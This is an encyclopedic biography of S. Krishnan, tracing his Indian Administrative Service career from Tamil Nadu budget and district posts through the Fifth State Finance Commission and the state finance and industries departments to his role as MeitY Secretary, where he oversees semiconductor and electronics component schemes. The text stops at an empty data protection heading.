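# S. Krishnan: career from the Tamil Nadu civil service to Secretary of India's IT ministry

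## Education and postings from 1989 to 2019

S. Krishnan is an Indian civil servant who has been Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) since 11 September 2023. He is the ministry's senior official, and its work covers electronics and semiconductor manufacturing, the information technology industry, internet governance, cybersecurity and emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence. He belongs to the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the senior career service whose officers run districts, state departments and central ministries. By 2023 he had served in the IAS for 34 years, about two thirds of them in the southern state of Tamil Nadu.

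### The career system

Krishnan belongs to the 1989 batch of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), in the Tamil Nadu cadre. An officer's batch is the year of entry, which governs seniority. The cadre, usually a single state, is assigned permanently by the central government. Most IAS officers enter through an annual national examination held by the Union Public Service Commission, and a smaller number are promoted from the states' own civil services. TNPCB's *Complete Bio Data*, the state pollution control board's record of another Tamil Nadu officer, lists service, cadre and allotment year. It also has entries for the start and expiry dates of central deputation and for whether the government has debarred the officer from it.

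Central deputation is a period when a state-cadre officer works for the Union government, normally before returning to the state. Krishnan worked in Tamil Nadu until 2000, held Union government posts for most or all of the time until about 2011, returned to the state, and left for Delhi again in 2023.

The minister in charge of an Indian ministry is a politician who answers to Parliament for it, makes its policy decisions or takes them to the cabinet, and can be replaced after an election or in a reshuffle. The secretary is a permanent official who advises the minister, turns decisions into orders and budgets, and runs the staff until transferred or retired. MeitY's minister is Ashwini Vaishnaw, so a policy that Krishnan announces is primarily the government's. State departments also have a minister and a secretary. The officers who head these departments often hold the rank of Principal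 Secretary or, one step higher, Additional Chief Secretary, and all of them serve under the state's Chief Secretary.

IAS officers retire at the end of the month in which they turn 60, though governments sometimes ask for short extensions. Indian Masterminds' *Tamil Nadu Seeks Extension for Chief Secretary M Sai Kumar* (2026) reported that the state asked in June 2026 to keep Sai Kumar for three months past his retirement date of 31 August. People in the administration had been talking about bringing Krishnan back to Tamil Nadu to take that job, and the request made this very unlikely. Krishnan was born on 29 June 1967, and Indian Masterminds gives June 2027, the month he turns 60, as the scheduled end of his time at MeitY.

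### Education

Krishnan took his first degree in history, reportedly at St. Stephen's College in Delhi, and then a postgraduate degree in economics. The Secretariat, a news outlet that covers the Indian bureaucracy, names both subjects in its profile *S Krishnan*. TNPL, the state-owned paper company on whose board he sat, lists the degrees as a B.A. (Hons) and an M.A. in Economics on its directors' page, *Thiru S Krishnan, I.A.S*. Neither profile gives a university or a year for the M.A.

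There is no good reason to credit Krishnan with a doctorate. Indian Masterminds calls him "Dr" but lists only his history and economics degrees, and TNPL uses "Thiru", the Tamil equivalent of "Mr".

### From the budget office to the IMF

Most public information about his early postings comes from two biographies: *S Krishnan*, on the website of the semiconductor industry association SEMI, and one from TNGIM 2024, Tamil Nadu's Global Investors Meet. They share whole sentences and clearly come from the same official text, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

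According to both biographies, Krishnan spent four years as Deputy Secretary (Budget) in the state finance department and three as Collector of Virudhunagar, a district in southern Tamil Nadu. Neither biography has dates for these posts, and it is unclear which came first. They almost certainly fall in the 1990s, because both ranks belong to roughly the first decade of an IAS career and he left for a Union government post in 2000. A deputy secretary on the budget side works on the annual estimates, for which departments request money and the finance department decides how much the state can afford.

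A Collector has a far wider job. Virudhunagar District's *District Collectorate* describes the Collector as head of the district and its District Magistrate, responsible for law and order. The Collector also handles planning and development, elections and arms licences. A District Revenue Officer runs the revenue administration and handles land, mines and civil supplies. The heads of the district's towns and its rural development agency help the Collector with the work of elected local councils. Krishnan later reviewed the finances of such councils across the state.

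Both biographies credit him with having "calmed a volatile situation" in Virudhunagar, but neither identifies the situation. It was most likely the caste violence of the late 1990s between Thevars, a locally dominant caste, and Pallars, a Dalit community (Dalits are castes formerly treated as untouchable). Human Rights Watch traced one round of it to April 1997, when the state announced a new bus corporation in Virudhunagar named after a Pallar figure. Thevars stoned the buses and refused to ride in them. On 2 May police arrested a Dalit leader, protests spread, and police shot dead two Dalits. Five days later police killed three Thevars at Sivakasi, in the same district. Over the following months, attacks and police raids drove thousands of Dalits from their homes across five southern districts. The state government counted at least 251 deaths from caste violence between August 1995 and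 October 1998. Outlook India's *On The Violence Threshold* listed Kamarajar, as Virudhunagar district was then called, among the five worst-hit districts.

Krishnan's link to the clashes is an inference. Human Rights Watch identified a different officer as Collector during the 1997 clashes. If Krishnan's three-year term ended with his move in 2000, it would have begun around 1997, after the first wave and during the violence that continued until the end of 1998. But the term could also have fallen earlier in the decade. Nobody outside the official biography has described what he did to calm the violence.

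The dates are firmer from 2000. Krishnan was Deputy Director of the Lal Bahadur Shastri National Academy of Administration, which trains new IAS officers, until 2004. He was then Private Secretary to the Union Finance Minister until 2007. BW Businessworld's *S Krishnan becomes MeitY secretary* identifies the minister as P. Chidambaram. A minister's private secretary runs the minister's office, controls the flow of files and visitors, and deals with the ministry's departments on the minister's behalf. The post ranks well below that of Secretary, but it brought Krishnan, who had a background in state budgets, close to national economic policymaking.

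His next known post was in Washington, as Senior Advisor in the office of an Executive Director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Executive Directors sit on the board that approves the Fund's loans and reviews its members' economies. Each represents one country or a group of countries. India shares a seat with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka, according to Business Standard's *Gokarn appointed IMF Executive Director*, so Krishnan's job would have involved speaking for four governments with quite different economies. When the board reviewed Bhutan's economy in 2024, for example, the Executive Director and a later Senior Advisor submitted statements on how the Bhutanese authorities were managing surplus cash in the banking system and how they viewed a proposed change to monetary policy, according to Business Bhutan's *IMF foresees growth in Asia Pacific Region*.

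He also represented India in two G20 expert groups. One dealt with the international financial architecture, the institutions and rules through which countries lend to and supervise one another. The other dealt with global financial safety nets, such as IMF credit and currency swaps between central banks, which countries can draw on in a crisis. The biographies do not date the Washington posting, but BW Businessworld wrote in 2023 that he was returning to central deputation after almost 12 years and that his last such posting had been abroad, so it ended around 2011.

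### Back in Tamil Nadu

Krishnan was the founding chief executive of the Tamil Nadu Infrastructure Development Board, which the state created under a 2012 law to prioritize infrastructure projects and bring private firms into them. He was also Principal Secretary of the Planning, Development and Special Initiatives Department and of Housing and Urban Development. The housing department oversees the Chennai Metropolitan Development Authority, which plans the state capital's growth, and the boards that build public housing and rehouse slum residents. SEMI adds that he managed companies that the state owned outright or with partners. Neither SEMI nor TNGIM 2024 gives dates for these roles or describes what he did in them.

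### The Fifth State Finance Commission

On 1 December 2014, Tamil Nadu set up its fifth State Finance Commission, with Krishnan as chairman, to cover the financial years 2017-18 to 2021-22. India's Constitution requires each state to appoint such a commission every five years to examine the finances of its elected local bodies and recommend how the state should share its revenue with them.

The commission had to recommend principles for dividing state taxes between the state and its local councils, say which taxes the councils should levy for themselves, and suggest ways to raise more revenue. The state had 12,524 village panchayats (elected village councils), 385 panchayat unions above them and 31 district panchayats above those. Urban areas had 12 municipal corporations, 124 municipalities and 528 town panchayats, the smallest kind of urban council.

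Three of Krishnan's four fellow members were the state's directors of municipal administration, town panchayats and rural development. The fourth was a member of Parliament, B. Senguttuvan. Counting Krishnan, officials of the state government, whose money was at stake, held four of the five seats. This may have made the recommendations practical, and perhaps also modest on the overall share. Krishnan's appointment was not unusual. The Tamil Nadu State Finance Commission's *History* lists the chairmen of the first, sixth and seventh commissions as retired IAS officers, but does not describe those of the second to fifth that way.

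The Fifth State Finance Commission built its own software and ran its own server, which local bodies could reach at any hour. Committees under two of the member directors drafted the questionnaires, and staff trained the people who would fill them in. Officials entered and checked village data at block level (a block is the area of a panchayat union) before uploading it. The commission then verified the entries for each local body and allowed corrections until it froze the data set. It held sittings in five cities and sent 33 questionnaires to department heads and other interested parties. It also gave the data to six outside agencies, including the Madras School of Economics and the Madras Institute of Development Studies, for separate studies. The commission still conceded in its report that data quality "remains a cause for concern".

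The commission found that local bodies depended heavily on the state. Rural bodies received Rs 31,333 crore (a crore is ten million) over the six years to 2015-16, excluding grants tied to government schemes. State Finance Commission transfers made up 59% of this, and the bodies' own taxes and fees made up 12%. Tamil Nadu ranked second among the states for the money it passed down and eleventh for the functions it handed over, according to a national ranking the commission cited. Water charges covered 30% of what town panchayats spent on running their water supply in 2010-11 and only 21% four years later.

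The commission recommended that local bodies continue to receive 10% of the state's net own tax revenue, which is the state's own tax collections minus collection costs and certain surcharges. It proposed dividing this 56:44 between rural and urban bodies. The table compares these proposals with those of earlier commissions. It draws on the Fifth State Finance Commission's report and, for the last row, the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Action Taken on the Recommendations* (March 2017).

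| Commission | Period covered | Share of state tax recommended | Rural : urban recommended | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1997–2002 | 8%, rising to 12% | 60:40 | 115 of 413 |
| Second | 2002–2007 | 8%, rising to 10% | 58:42 | 283 of 386 |
| Third | 2007–2012 | 10% | 58:42 | 91 of 308 |
| Fourth | 2012–2017 | 10% | 56:44 | 116 of 130 |
| Fifth | 2017–2022 | 10% | 56:44 | 154 of 161 |

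The figures for the fourth and fifth commissions include recommendations that the government accepted with changes. For the fourth, the report gives 112 in one chapter and itemises 116 in another. The fourth commission had also proposed the 56:44 split, but the government had kept 58:42. This time the government agreed, which moved two percentage points of the transfer to the towns, where nearly half the population now lived.

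Out of every Rs 100 of net state tax, Rs 5.60 would go to rural bodies and Rs 4.40 to urban ones. A fifth of the rural money would first go into a fund for capital works and a tenth into a pool. Councils in deficit would get 40% of the pool, councils with special problems another 40%, and the state's water supply board the remaining 20% towards its losses on shared supply schemes. District panchayats, panchayat unions and village panchayats would share the rest in the ratio 8:37:55. Within each tier, the formula gave 60% weight to population, 15% to area, 15% to the number of people from Scheduled Castes and Tribes (the groups for which the Constitution provides special protection) and 10% to how far consumption per person lagged behind. The urban formula gave 65% weight to population and replaced the caste and tribe measure with the proportion of people living in slums, weighted at 10%.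 Each village panchayat would get at least Rs 7 lakh a year (a lakh is 100,000), up from Rs 5 lakh.

These formulas also applied to some Union grants. The Union's Finance Commission had told states to distribute its basic grants to local bodies by the formula of their most recent State Finance Commission, provided the state had accepted it.

Krishnan's commission delivered its report on 27 December 2016 according to the government's memorandum, or on 31 December according to the State Finance Commission's website. The state formally accepted the recommendations in an order of 31 March 2017, according to the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Finance Commission* page. Of the 161 decisions in the memorandum, 144 are acceptances without changes, 10 are acceptances with changes and 7 are refusals.

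The largest cut was to the target for property tax, the main tax that towns can raise for themselves. The commission wanted collections to reach 0.60% of gross state domestic product (GSDP), the value of what the state's economy produces in a year, by 2021-22. The government lowered the target to 0.25% without giving a reason, though it apparently objected to the size of the bill that voters would see. At 2015-16 GSDP, the commission's target would have raised about Rs 7,280 crore a year and the government's about Rs 3,030 crore. The government still accepted nearly everything the commission proposed for raising collections: satellite-based mapping of properties, online self-assessment, a new valuation method based on land prices and building type, and no further delay to the general revision of rates, which some towns had not carried out since 1998.

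The refusals were mostly smaller. The government turned down rebates for prompt payment, saying it had to collect the tax in full, and rewards for streets with good payment records, which it thought cumbersome. It also rejected a plan to let local bodies spend through the state treasury, because this might curtail their freedom. The commission had asked the state to stop pooling the surcharge on stamp duty (a tax on property transactions) and to give each local body the revenue raised in its own area. The government agreed to this in the memorandum's chapter on rural bodies but refused it in the urban chapter, saying that the pool paid for priority works such as roads.

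The commission proposed paying local bodies the Rs 552 crore they were owed in arrears in the first year, but the government spread the payments over three years. The commission had also designed an incentive fund for urban bodies that raised their property tax collection by more than 20%, with unspent money returning to the state after five years. The government changed this to the towns' benefit by letting the municipal departments keep the unspent money for local works.

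The 96% acceptance rate was far higher than the first commission's 28%, but accepting a recommendation committed the government to little. Krishnan's commission found that the state had carried out 73 of the 116 recommendations it had accepted from the previous commission. For example, the fourth commission asked for a 25% increase in bus stand fees, and the government accepted but issued no order. The fifth asked for a 50% increase, and the government accepted again.

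To deal with this, the commission proposed a permanent cell in the finance department, based on a model from neighbouring Kerala, to follow up on the recommendations of State Finance Commissions. The government accepted this proposal too, and in 2019 Krishnan took charge of the finance department, where the cell was supposed to sit.

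## Running Tamil Nadu's finance and industries departments, 2019 to 2023

### Taking over the finance department

Krishnan became Tamil Nadu's Finance Secretary between 30 June and 18 July 2019, after the state made K. Shanmugam Chief Secretary. Shanmugam had been Finance Secretary since 2010, under governments of both main parties. DT Next's *Finance Secy Shanmugham appointed Chief Secretary* (2019) reported speculation that either the Chief Minister's secretary or Krishnan, then housing secretary, would succeed him. Shanmugam took office as Chief Secretary on 30 June, according to DT Next's *New TN Chief Secretary, DGP take charge* (2019). On 18 July Krishnan signed the Tamil Nadu Finance Department's *G.O.Ms.No.223* (2019), which cut the interest rate on state employees' provident fund savings from 8% to 7.9%.

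He signed that order as Principal Secretary. By 20 December, when he signed the Tamil Nadu Finance Department's *G.O.Ms.No.393* (2019) on retirement payments, he was an Additional Chief Secretary. The promotion probably reflected seniority more than his work in the new post, since Indian Mandarins' *Sanctions have been accorded for creation of temporary post* lists eight other officers of the 1989 batch who were promoted with him.

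As Finance Secretary, Krishnan ran the state's yearly budget process. *Modernizing Budget Formulation and Managing Fiscal Risks* (Fisher, Petrie and colleagues, 2020), a review the state requested from the IMF, describes how the process worked in his time. Each September, departments had about three weeks to write their spending requests. They argued over them with finance officials in October, and the budget was ready by about January. During the year, the finance department could still delay or hold back money. It also managed the state's borrowing and had a bureau for state-owned companies. It had limited freedom over spending because salaries, pensions and interest took up more than 63% of the state's current spending.

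### The 2020-21 budget

O. Panneerselvam, the finance minister and Deputy Chief Minister, presented the first full budget during Krishnan's time in the post, for 2020-21, on 14 February 2020. State law capped the fiscal deficit, roughly what the government borrows in a year, at 3% of GSDP and total debt at 25%. The budget was within both limits. PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi organisation that analyses legislation and budgets, put the planned fiscal deficit at Rs 59,346 crore, or 2.84% of GSDP. Debt would reach about Rs 4.57 lakh crore (a lakh crore is a trillion), or 21.8%.

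The weak point was the revenue deficit, the part of the gap that comes from day-to-day spending rather than from building assets such as roads. The law required the state to eliminate it, but the budget planned for a revenue deficit of Rs 21,618 crore, about double an earlier projection. Panneerselvam blamed the debt that the state had taken over from its electricity company, a delayed pay rise for government staff and slow growth in tax revenue, The Hindu reported. He also complained of an "unprecedented" drop in the state's share of Union taxes, which was Rs 7,586 crore below the budgeted amount in 2019-20.

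The February 2020 budget estimated the 2019-20 fiscal deficit at 2.97% of GSDP, just under the limit. The actual figure was 3.26%, according to the Tamil Nadu Finance Department's *White Paper on Tamil Nadu Government's Finances* (2021). The revenue deficit was Rs 35,909 crore, two and a half times the original plan. Covid-19 can explain only a little of this, because the financial year ended on 31 March 2020, a week into India's national lockdown. Krishnan had inherited the 2019-20 budget from Shanmugam, but his own department made the 2.97% estimate with six weeks of the year left.

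The pandemic then severely disrupted the 2020-21 budget. The table compares the February 2020 budget with the actual figures that PRS Legislative Research published two years later.

| 2020-21, Rs crore | Planned | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's own taxes | 133,530 | 106,153 | −27,377 |
| State's non-tax revenue | 15,899 | 10,422 | −5,477 |
| Share of Union taxes | 32,849 | 24,925 | −7,924 |
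| Union grants | 37,097 | 32,577 | −4,520 |
| All receipts except borrowing | 224,739 | 179,322 | −45,417 |
| Spending except debt repayment | 284,086 | 273,305 | −10,781 |
| Fiscal deficit | 59,346 | 87,742 | +28,396 |

Receipts were 20% below plan and spending was 4% below. The largest shortfall, Rs 12,557 crore, was in sales tax, which the state still charges on petrol and some other goods. The state's share of the goods and services tax (GST), which replaced most other sales taxes in 2017, was Rs 8,254 crore below plan.

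The deficit came to 4.61% of GSDP, 1.8 percentage points above plan. Roughly 0.4 points of the overshoot arose because the economy was about 9% smaller than the budget had assumed, and extra borrowing accounts for the rest. The 4.61% figure excludes Rs 6,241 crore that the Union government lent Tamil Nadu to make up for lost GST revenue, on the grounds that the Union would service the loan from its own levy. With the loan included, the deficit was Rs 93,983 crore, or about 4.9% of GSDP.

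Krishnan's department made a large increase in relief during the pandemic while total spending hardly changed. Social welfare and nutrition cost Rs 24,520 crore against a planned Rs 14,072 crore, but salaries and pensions together came in about Rs 15,300 crore under budget, and investment in roads, buildings and other assets about Rs 3,300 crore under. The department had long held spending below the approved amounts, which the IMF team thought was a problem.

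### What the IMF advised

The team was in Chennai from 3 to 17 December 2019. Krishnan, who had worked at the IMF himself, briefed its members when they arrived and received their draft when they left. They were reviewing a system he had run for only five months, and most of their data stopped at 2017-18.

Fisher and colleagues credited Tamil Nadu with "strong fiscal discipline" and skilled finance staff. But they thought the state had met its deficit targets partly by delaying payments, putting too little into its reserve funds and letting state-owned companies borrow outside the budget. In most of the years they examined, the state both collected and spent noticeably less than it had budgeted. These shortfalls partly cancelled out, so the deficit looked better controlled than revenue and spending were.

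They traced the errors to the order in which officials prepared the budget. Departments made their requests without any ceiling, and the finance department then raised its revenue forecast until the total fitted the deficit target. The medium-term plan attached to the 2019-20 budget projected growth of about 13% a year in the state's own taxes, but only 8 to 10% in the economy. Ministers also kept announcing new schemes after the budget had passed. One state office was tracking 10,000 announcements made between 2011 and 2019, and only 7% of them came from budget speeches.

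The main recommendation was to reverse the order. From April to June, a new unit in the finance department would forecast the economy and the state's revenue. The government would then set a ceiling for each department, which would have at least two months to plan within it. The team suggested trying this first with a few departments, such as industries. It also wanted the state to publish a short budget for citizens and, later, an annual statement of the risks to its finances. The team advised the state to start monitoring the finances of local governments, three years after Krishnan's State Finance Commission had complained about the quality of local data.

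The most urgent advice was about TANGEDCO, the state-owned electricity company, which charged less for power than it cost. The team wanted the government to tell the company to apply for higher prices at once, and to bring in outside advisers to work out who benefited from the cheap power. The state budgeted Rs 4,266 crore to cover TANGEDCO's losses in 2020-21 but ended up allocating Rs 8,373 crore. For 2022-23 it budgeted Rs 13,108 crore, equal to almost a third of what it planned to invest in new assets that year.

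### The change of government and the white paper

The AIADMK, which had governed Tamil Nadu since 2011, lost the 2021 election to its rival, the DMK. The News Minute reported that the new government replaced the Chief Secretary on 7 May and moved him to chair the state paper company. Krishnan stayed in his post, and The Hindu later described him as one of the few IAS officers whom the new government had kept in place. This suggests that the new ministers trusted him, or at least wanted someone who knew the accounts.

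On 9 August 2021 the new finance minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, released the white paper on the state's finances. Krishnan was the senior official in the finance department, which issued the paper and had prepared the last budgets it criticised. It is unclear how much of the text he wrote. The political language was presumably the minister's, including a passage that The News Minute quoted about reforms that "any responsible Government" would have carried out years earlier.

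The criticism centred on the revenue deficit. Tamil Nadu had run a revenue surplus in five of the seven years to 2012-13 and a deficit in every year since. In 2017-18 and 2018-19 its revenue deficit was about 1.5% of GSDP, while the average for all states was 0.1% and Gujarat, Karnataka and Maharashtra had surpluses or balanced accounts. Revenue deficits made up 15% of the fiscal deficit in 2011-16 and 52% in 2016-21, so the state was increasingly borrowing to pay its running costs. The Tamil Nadu Finance Department called the trend "truly alarming".

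This sounds very different from the IMF team's assessment 20 months earlier that the state's finances compared favourably with those of other Indian states. Much of the difference comes from the measure each preferred. The IMF team looked mainly at total debt and the fiscal deficit, which Tamil Nadu had mostly kept within its own limits. It also noticed the other problem, that revenue covered about 98% of the state's running costs in 2013-14 but only about 85% by the time of the visit. The pandemic then pushed the fiscal deficit far over its limit as well.

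The white paper is convincing on the long decline, but its figures for 2020-21 need care because they came from preliminary accounts. Those accounts put the fiscal deficit at Rs 92,305 crore, or 4.43% of GSDP. The final deficit was about Rs 4,600 crore smaller but a larger share of GSDP, at 4.61%. The preliminary percentage was almost certainly too low, because the revenue deficit figures in the same table imply a GSDP of about Rs 19.4 lakh crore, which would make the preliminary fiscal deficit 4.8%.

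Krishnan is only partly responsible for the revenue deficit. It had reached Rs 23,459 crore in 2018-19, before he arrived, and most of the later increase came because revenue collapsed during the pandemic. The overshoot in 2019-20 is harder to excuse, because the deficit exceeded an estimate his own department had made late in the year.

Four days after the white paper, the Tamil Nadu Finance Department (2021) issued a revised budget for 2021-22 over Krishnan's signature, with a planned fiscal deficit of 4.33% of GSDP. By the following March the government expected 3.80%, with receipts 1% above the budget and spending 3% below it. This was an improvement after years of inflated revenue forecasts, although Krishnan had left the department by then. The state also amended its fiscal law in 2021 to give itself until 2023-24 to eliminate the revenue deficit and bring the fiscal deficit back to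 3%.

The improvement did not last. In June 2026 a later state government published its own white paper, which put direct debt at about Rs 10 lakh crore, up from Rs 5.13 lakh crore in April 2021. M.A. Siddique, the finance secretary who presented it, had overseen expenditure under Krishnan in 2019. According to The Week (2026), he said the situation had been bad in 2021 and added, "It is worse now."

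### The move to industries

On 6 November 2021 the government moved Krishnan to the Industries Department. He swapped jobs with N. Muruganandam, who became Finance Secretary, according to DT Next's *Finance Secy Krishnan shifted to Industries*.

Krishnan ran the industries department from November 2021 to August 2023, according to SEMI. The Tamil Nadu Global Investors Meet biography wrongly gives his start date as March 2020. He signed the revised budget as head of the finance department in August 2021, and Muruganandam held the industries post until the two men swapped posts.

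The Industries, Investment Promotion and Commerce Department's main job was to persuade companies to build factories and offices in Tamil Nadu rather than elsewhere. Krishnan described his approach in *MEITY will be a challenging and interesting assignment*, an interview he gave to Industrial Economist as he left in 2023. He wanted older industries, such as textiles, leather and cars, to grow by adopting new technology, while the state pursued newer ones, mainly electronics and electric vehicles. He also hoped to attract research centres and the offices where multinational companies run their engineering and back-office work, because more than half of the state's young people were going into higher education and would want such jobs.

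Krishnan thought that people in Tamil Nadu tended to underestimate the state. He said its income per person had been below the national average when India opened up its economy in 1991 and had since risen to almost twice the average. He slightly overstated the rise, as the ratio was about 1.7 in 2020-21.

In the state budget of March 2022, the first after his move, the government promised industrial parks in five districts, a Rs 100 crore fund for infrastructure that exporters could share, and a new policy for footwear and leather. It also allowed government bodies to buy innovative products worth up to Rs 50 lakh directly from start-ups. Some of these measures were for small firms and may not have been Krishnan's responsibility. In June 2023 the industries minister said the state was committed to creating 150,000 jobs in electric vehicles within five years.

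### The trillion-dollar goal

These policies were meant to help achieve Chief Minister M.K. Stalin's goal of making Tamil Nadu a trillion-dollar economy by 2030. Krishnan called this "a stretch target" and said it would take consistent double-digit growth, which was itself "quite challenging". He still thought the target was achievable, and preferred it to one so distant that people would give up halfway.

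The target is harder to reach than his description suggests. The state projected a GSDP of Rs 24.8 lakh crore for 2022-23, or about $310 billion at the approximate exchange rate then of 80 rupees to the dollar. To reach $1 trillion in 2030-31, eight years later, the economy would have to grow by 15.7% a year in dollars. To reach it in 2029-30, it would have to grow by 18.2% a year. These rates include inflation, which makes them easier to reach, but they assume that the rupee holds its value against the dollar. If the rupee lost 2.5% a year, growth in rupees would have to be about 19% a year for the later date and 21% for the earlier one.

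The state projected that its economy would grow 14% in rupees in 2022-23, including inflation. If it grew that fast every year and the rupee did not fall, it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2031-32. Growth of 10% a year in dollars would bring it to only about $670 billion by 2030-31. Double-digit growth was necessary, as Krishnan said, but growth in the low double digits would leave the state far short of a trillion dollars. Before the pandemic, its economy had been growing by 7 to 8% a year after inflation.

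Krishnan did much of the groundwork for the Global Investors Meet planned for 2024, one of the department's main tools for attracting the necessary investment. He left in August 2023, but told Industrial Economist that his departure would not matter much because the state's system did not depend on any one person.

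## Secretary of the IT ministry since September 2023

### The appointment

Alkesh Kumar Sharma retired as Secretary of MeitY in Delhi on 31 August 2023. The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which is headed by the Prime Minister and approves appointments to the most senior civil service posts, had chosen Krishnan to succeed him. Krishnan took charge on 11 September.

Krishnan's closest contact with the ministry's field had been trying to bring electronics factories to Tamil Nadu. As he left Chennai, he told Industrial Economist that he was "not a technologist by training" and expected a steep learning curve. He said he knew about the ministry only from public information and still had to find out its priorities.

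Krishnan already had a view on hardware. He said that countries that used to tell governments to stay out of business were now encouraging chipmakers to build at home or in friendly countries. India benefited as a friendly country, but it was also competing with the governments that had made the policy. He added that any incentives India offered would affect its local market, so it had to design them carefully. He thought India should start by persuading established manufacturers to produce locally.

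### The ministry

Businessworld reported that Krishnan would oversee the semiconductor programme, the introduction of a new data protection law and the drafting of a Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000 that would cover cybersecurity, online safety and privacy. The ministry also runs CERT-In, the national team that handles cyber incidents, and the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme.

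Ashwini Vaishnaw was already the minister when Krishnan arrived, and still held the post when the Cabinet approved the ministry's largest programme in July 2026. Vaishnaw was also railways minister in 2023, so he probably left more of MeitY's daily business to its officials than a full-time minister would have. Jitin Prasada replaced Rajeev Chandrasekhar as junior minister in June 2024.

Krishnan also chairs the National Internet Exchange of India (NIXI), according to IANS's *Need to build trust, resilience and security across internet ecosystem* (2026). NIXI is a non-profit company that runs the points where Indian internet providers pass traffic to one another, so that a message between two Indian users need not travel abroad. It also manages the .in domain. As chair, he has a direct say in running part of the internet's infrastructure, as well as in the rules for it.

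### Semiconductors

The India Semiconductor Mission, which the government set up before Krishnan arrived, pays part of the cost of designing and making chips in India. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits onto wafers of silicon or a similar material. A packaging plant then cuts the wafers into chips, seals them in casings and tests them. Packaging is cheaper and easier than fabrication, and most of India's new plants only do packaging.

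The first phase of the mission had a budget of Rs 76,000 crore, according to The Pioneer's *Finance Ministry panel clears Rs 1.25 lakh cr outlay for ISM 2.0* (2026). The government approved 12 plants with a combined investment of more than Rs 1.64 lakh crore. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, the official announcement of the second phase, lists them as nine packaging plants, one silicon fab, one silicon carbide fab and one plant for small LED displays. By July 2026 three companies, Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi, had begun commercial production, all in packaging. The first fab should open in 2028.

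The government announced the second phase, Semicon 2.0, in the February 2026 budget, and a finance ministry committee had cleared Rs 1.25 lakh crore for it by 1 July. ThePrint's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore for Semicon Mission 2.0* (2026) reported that the Cabinet approved a slightly larger sum, Rs 1.275 lakh crore, on 15 July and that Vaishnaw announced the decision. Krishnan's public role was to explain the scheme to companies at an industry conference two weeks later. As secretary he was responsible for the proposal that reached the Cabinet, but how much of it he designed is not public.

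In *ISM 2.0 Marks 'Landmark Year' for India's Semiconductor Push*, Yadav (2026) reported that Krishnan told the companies the biggest change from the first phase was that the government would also support firms making the equipment, materials, gases and chemicals that chip plants need. He hoped for four or five more fabs, although the ones he listed add up to five or six: one for logic chips, one for memory, one for displays, and two or three for compound semiconductors. Compound semiconductors are materials such as silicon carbide that suit power electronics and radio equipment.

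He also announced changes to government support for chip design. Support had been limited to start-ups and small firms and capped at Rs 50 crore, which Krishnan said was too little to design a viable chip. Larger companies would now qualify, and the government would invest alongside venture capital and private equity funds. Investors would in effect choose which firms got public money. Officials would not have to judge chip designs, but chips that matter for security and have no large market could be left out.

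The government can also help such chips by creating a market for them. Krishnan gave the example of CCTV cameras. After concerns about the security of foreign chips, the government restricted where camera makers could buy their parts. Two design firms that the mission supported were by then producing chips for Indian camera manufacturers, and he wanted to repeat this in other sensitive products.

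The government expects Semicon 2.0 to attract about Rs 4 lakh crore of investment. That is roughly Rs 3.1 for every rupee of public money, compared with Rs 2.2 in the first phase if the government spends that phase's whole budget. This assumes that companies will put in more of their own money than before, even though the government is now asking them to build more fabs, which are riskier. Some of the new support goes to suppliers and design firms, whose projects may need less subsidy, but the forecast still looks optimistic. According to the official scheme page, India Semiconductor Mission's *Semicon 2.0*, each project can take up to six years, and the government will pay its share in step with the company's.

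The scheme was at an early stage in late 2026. The ministry opened the scheme's web portal on or shortly before 6 November, according to Business Standard's *Govt clears 12 electronics manufacturing proposals worth over ₹7,500 cr* (2026).

Krishnan was more cautious about the long run. He said Taiwan had taken about six decades to build its chip industry, while India's serious effort was barely five years old and would need another ten to fifteen. India has 20% of the world's chip designers but too few people experienced in running fabs and packaging plants. For now it is making older chips, with features of 28 to 110 nanometres, because they cost less and suit a new industry. There is a market for these chips in cars, appliances and industrial equipment, but India will still have to import the most advanced processors.

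### Electronics components

India's phone and electronics factories mostly assemble imported parts, so much of the value of each product goes abroad. The Electronics Components Manufacturing Scheme, which the Cabinet approved in March 2025, pays companies to make the parts in India. Depending on the product, the payment is based on a company's sales, its investment or both. The government aims to raise the share of a product's value that comes from India.

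In November 2026, Krishnan said the government had raised the ECMS budget from a little over Rs 22,000 crore to Rs 40,000 crore, according to Business Today's *Govt clears 12 fresh proposals worth ₹7,503 cr* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Centre Approves 12 Electronics Manufacturing Projects Worth Over ₹7,500 Crore Under ECMS* reported that the ministry had by then approved 118 projects with a proposed investment of Rs 77,000 crore, above the original target.

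The ministry's approvals have moved steadily back along the supply chain. In August it approved 31 projects, some of them for parts that had never been made in India, such as filters, coils and speakers, according to Kumar (2026), in *Centre clears 31 more ECMS projects; approved investment crosses Rs 69,500 crore*. The 12 projects it approved in November included production of copper foil for circuit boards and batteries, battery materials, plastic film and specialist ceramics. These materials matter more than the size of the investment suggests, because a country that makes circuit boards from imported copper foil still depends on foreign suppliers.

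The 12 projects should produce goods worth about Rs 39,000 crore and create about 7,200 jobs. The investment comes to just over Rs 1 crore per job. The projects are therefore much better suited to reducing imports than to employing large numbers of people, which was a main purpose of the factories Krishnan sought for Tamil Nadu.

All of these figures describe what companies have promised. Business Standard's *Beyond assembly* (2026) asked whether policy support could create suppliers able to compete worldwide. Approvals cannot answer that question, which depends on whether manufacturers in India buy the local parts once the payments end. The budget is also large relative to the investment approved so far, at about half the amount, although companies were still applying in November and Krishnan said the ministry was considering further changes.

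In July 2026 the Cabinet also approved a new scheme for mobile phone manufacturing. Krishnan said this scheme and Semicon 2.0 would together cost Rs 1.90 lakh crore, which leaves about Rs 62,500 crore for phones. Including the components scheme, his ministry now has about Rs 2.3 lakh crore to spend on hardware over several years. For comparison, the Tamil Nadu government spent Rs 2.73 lakh crore in total in 2020-21, when he ran its finance department.

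### Data protection

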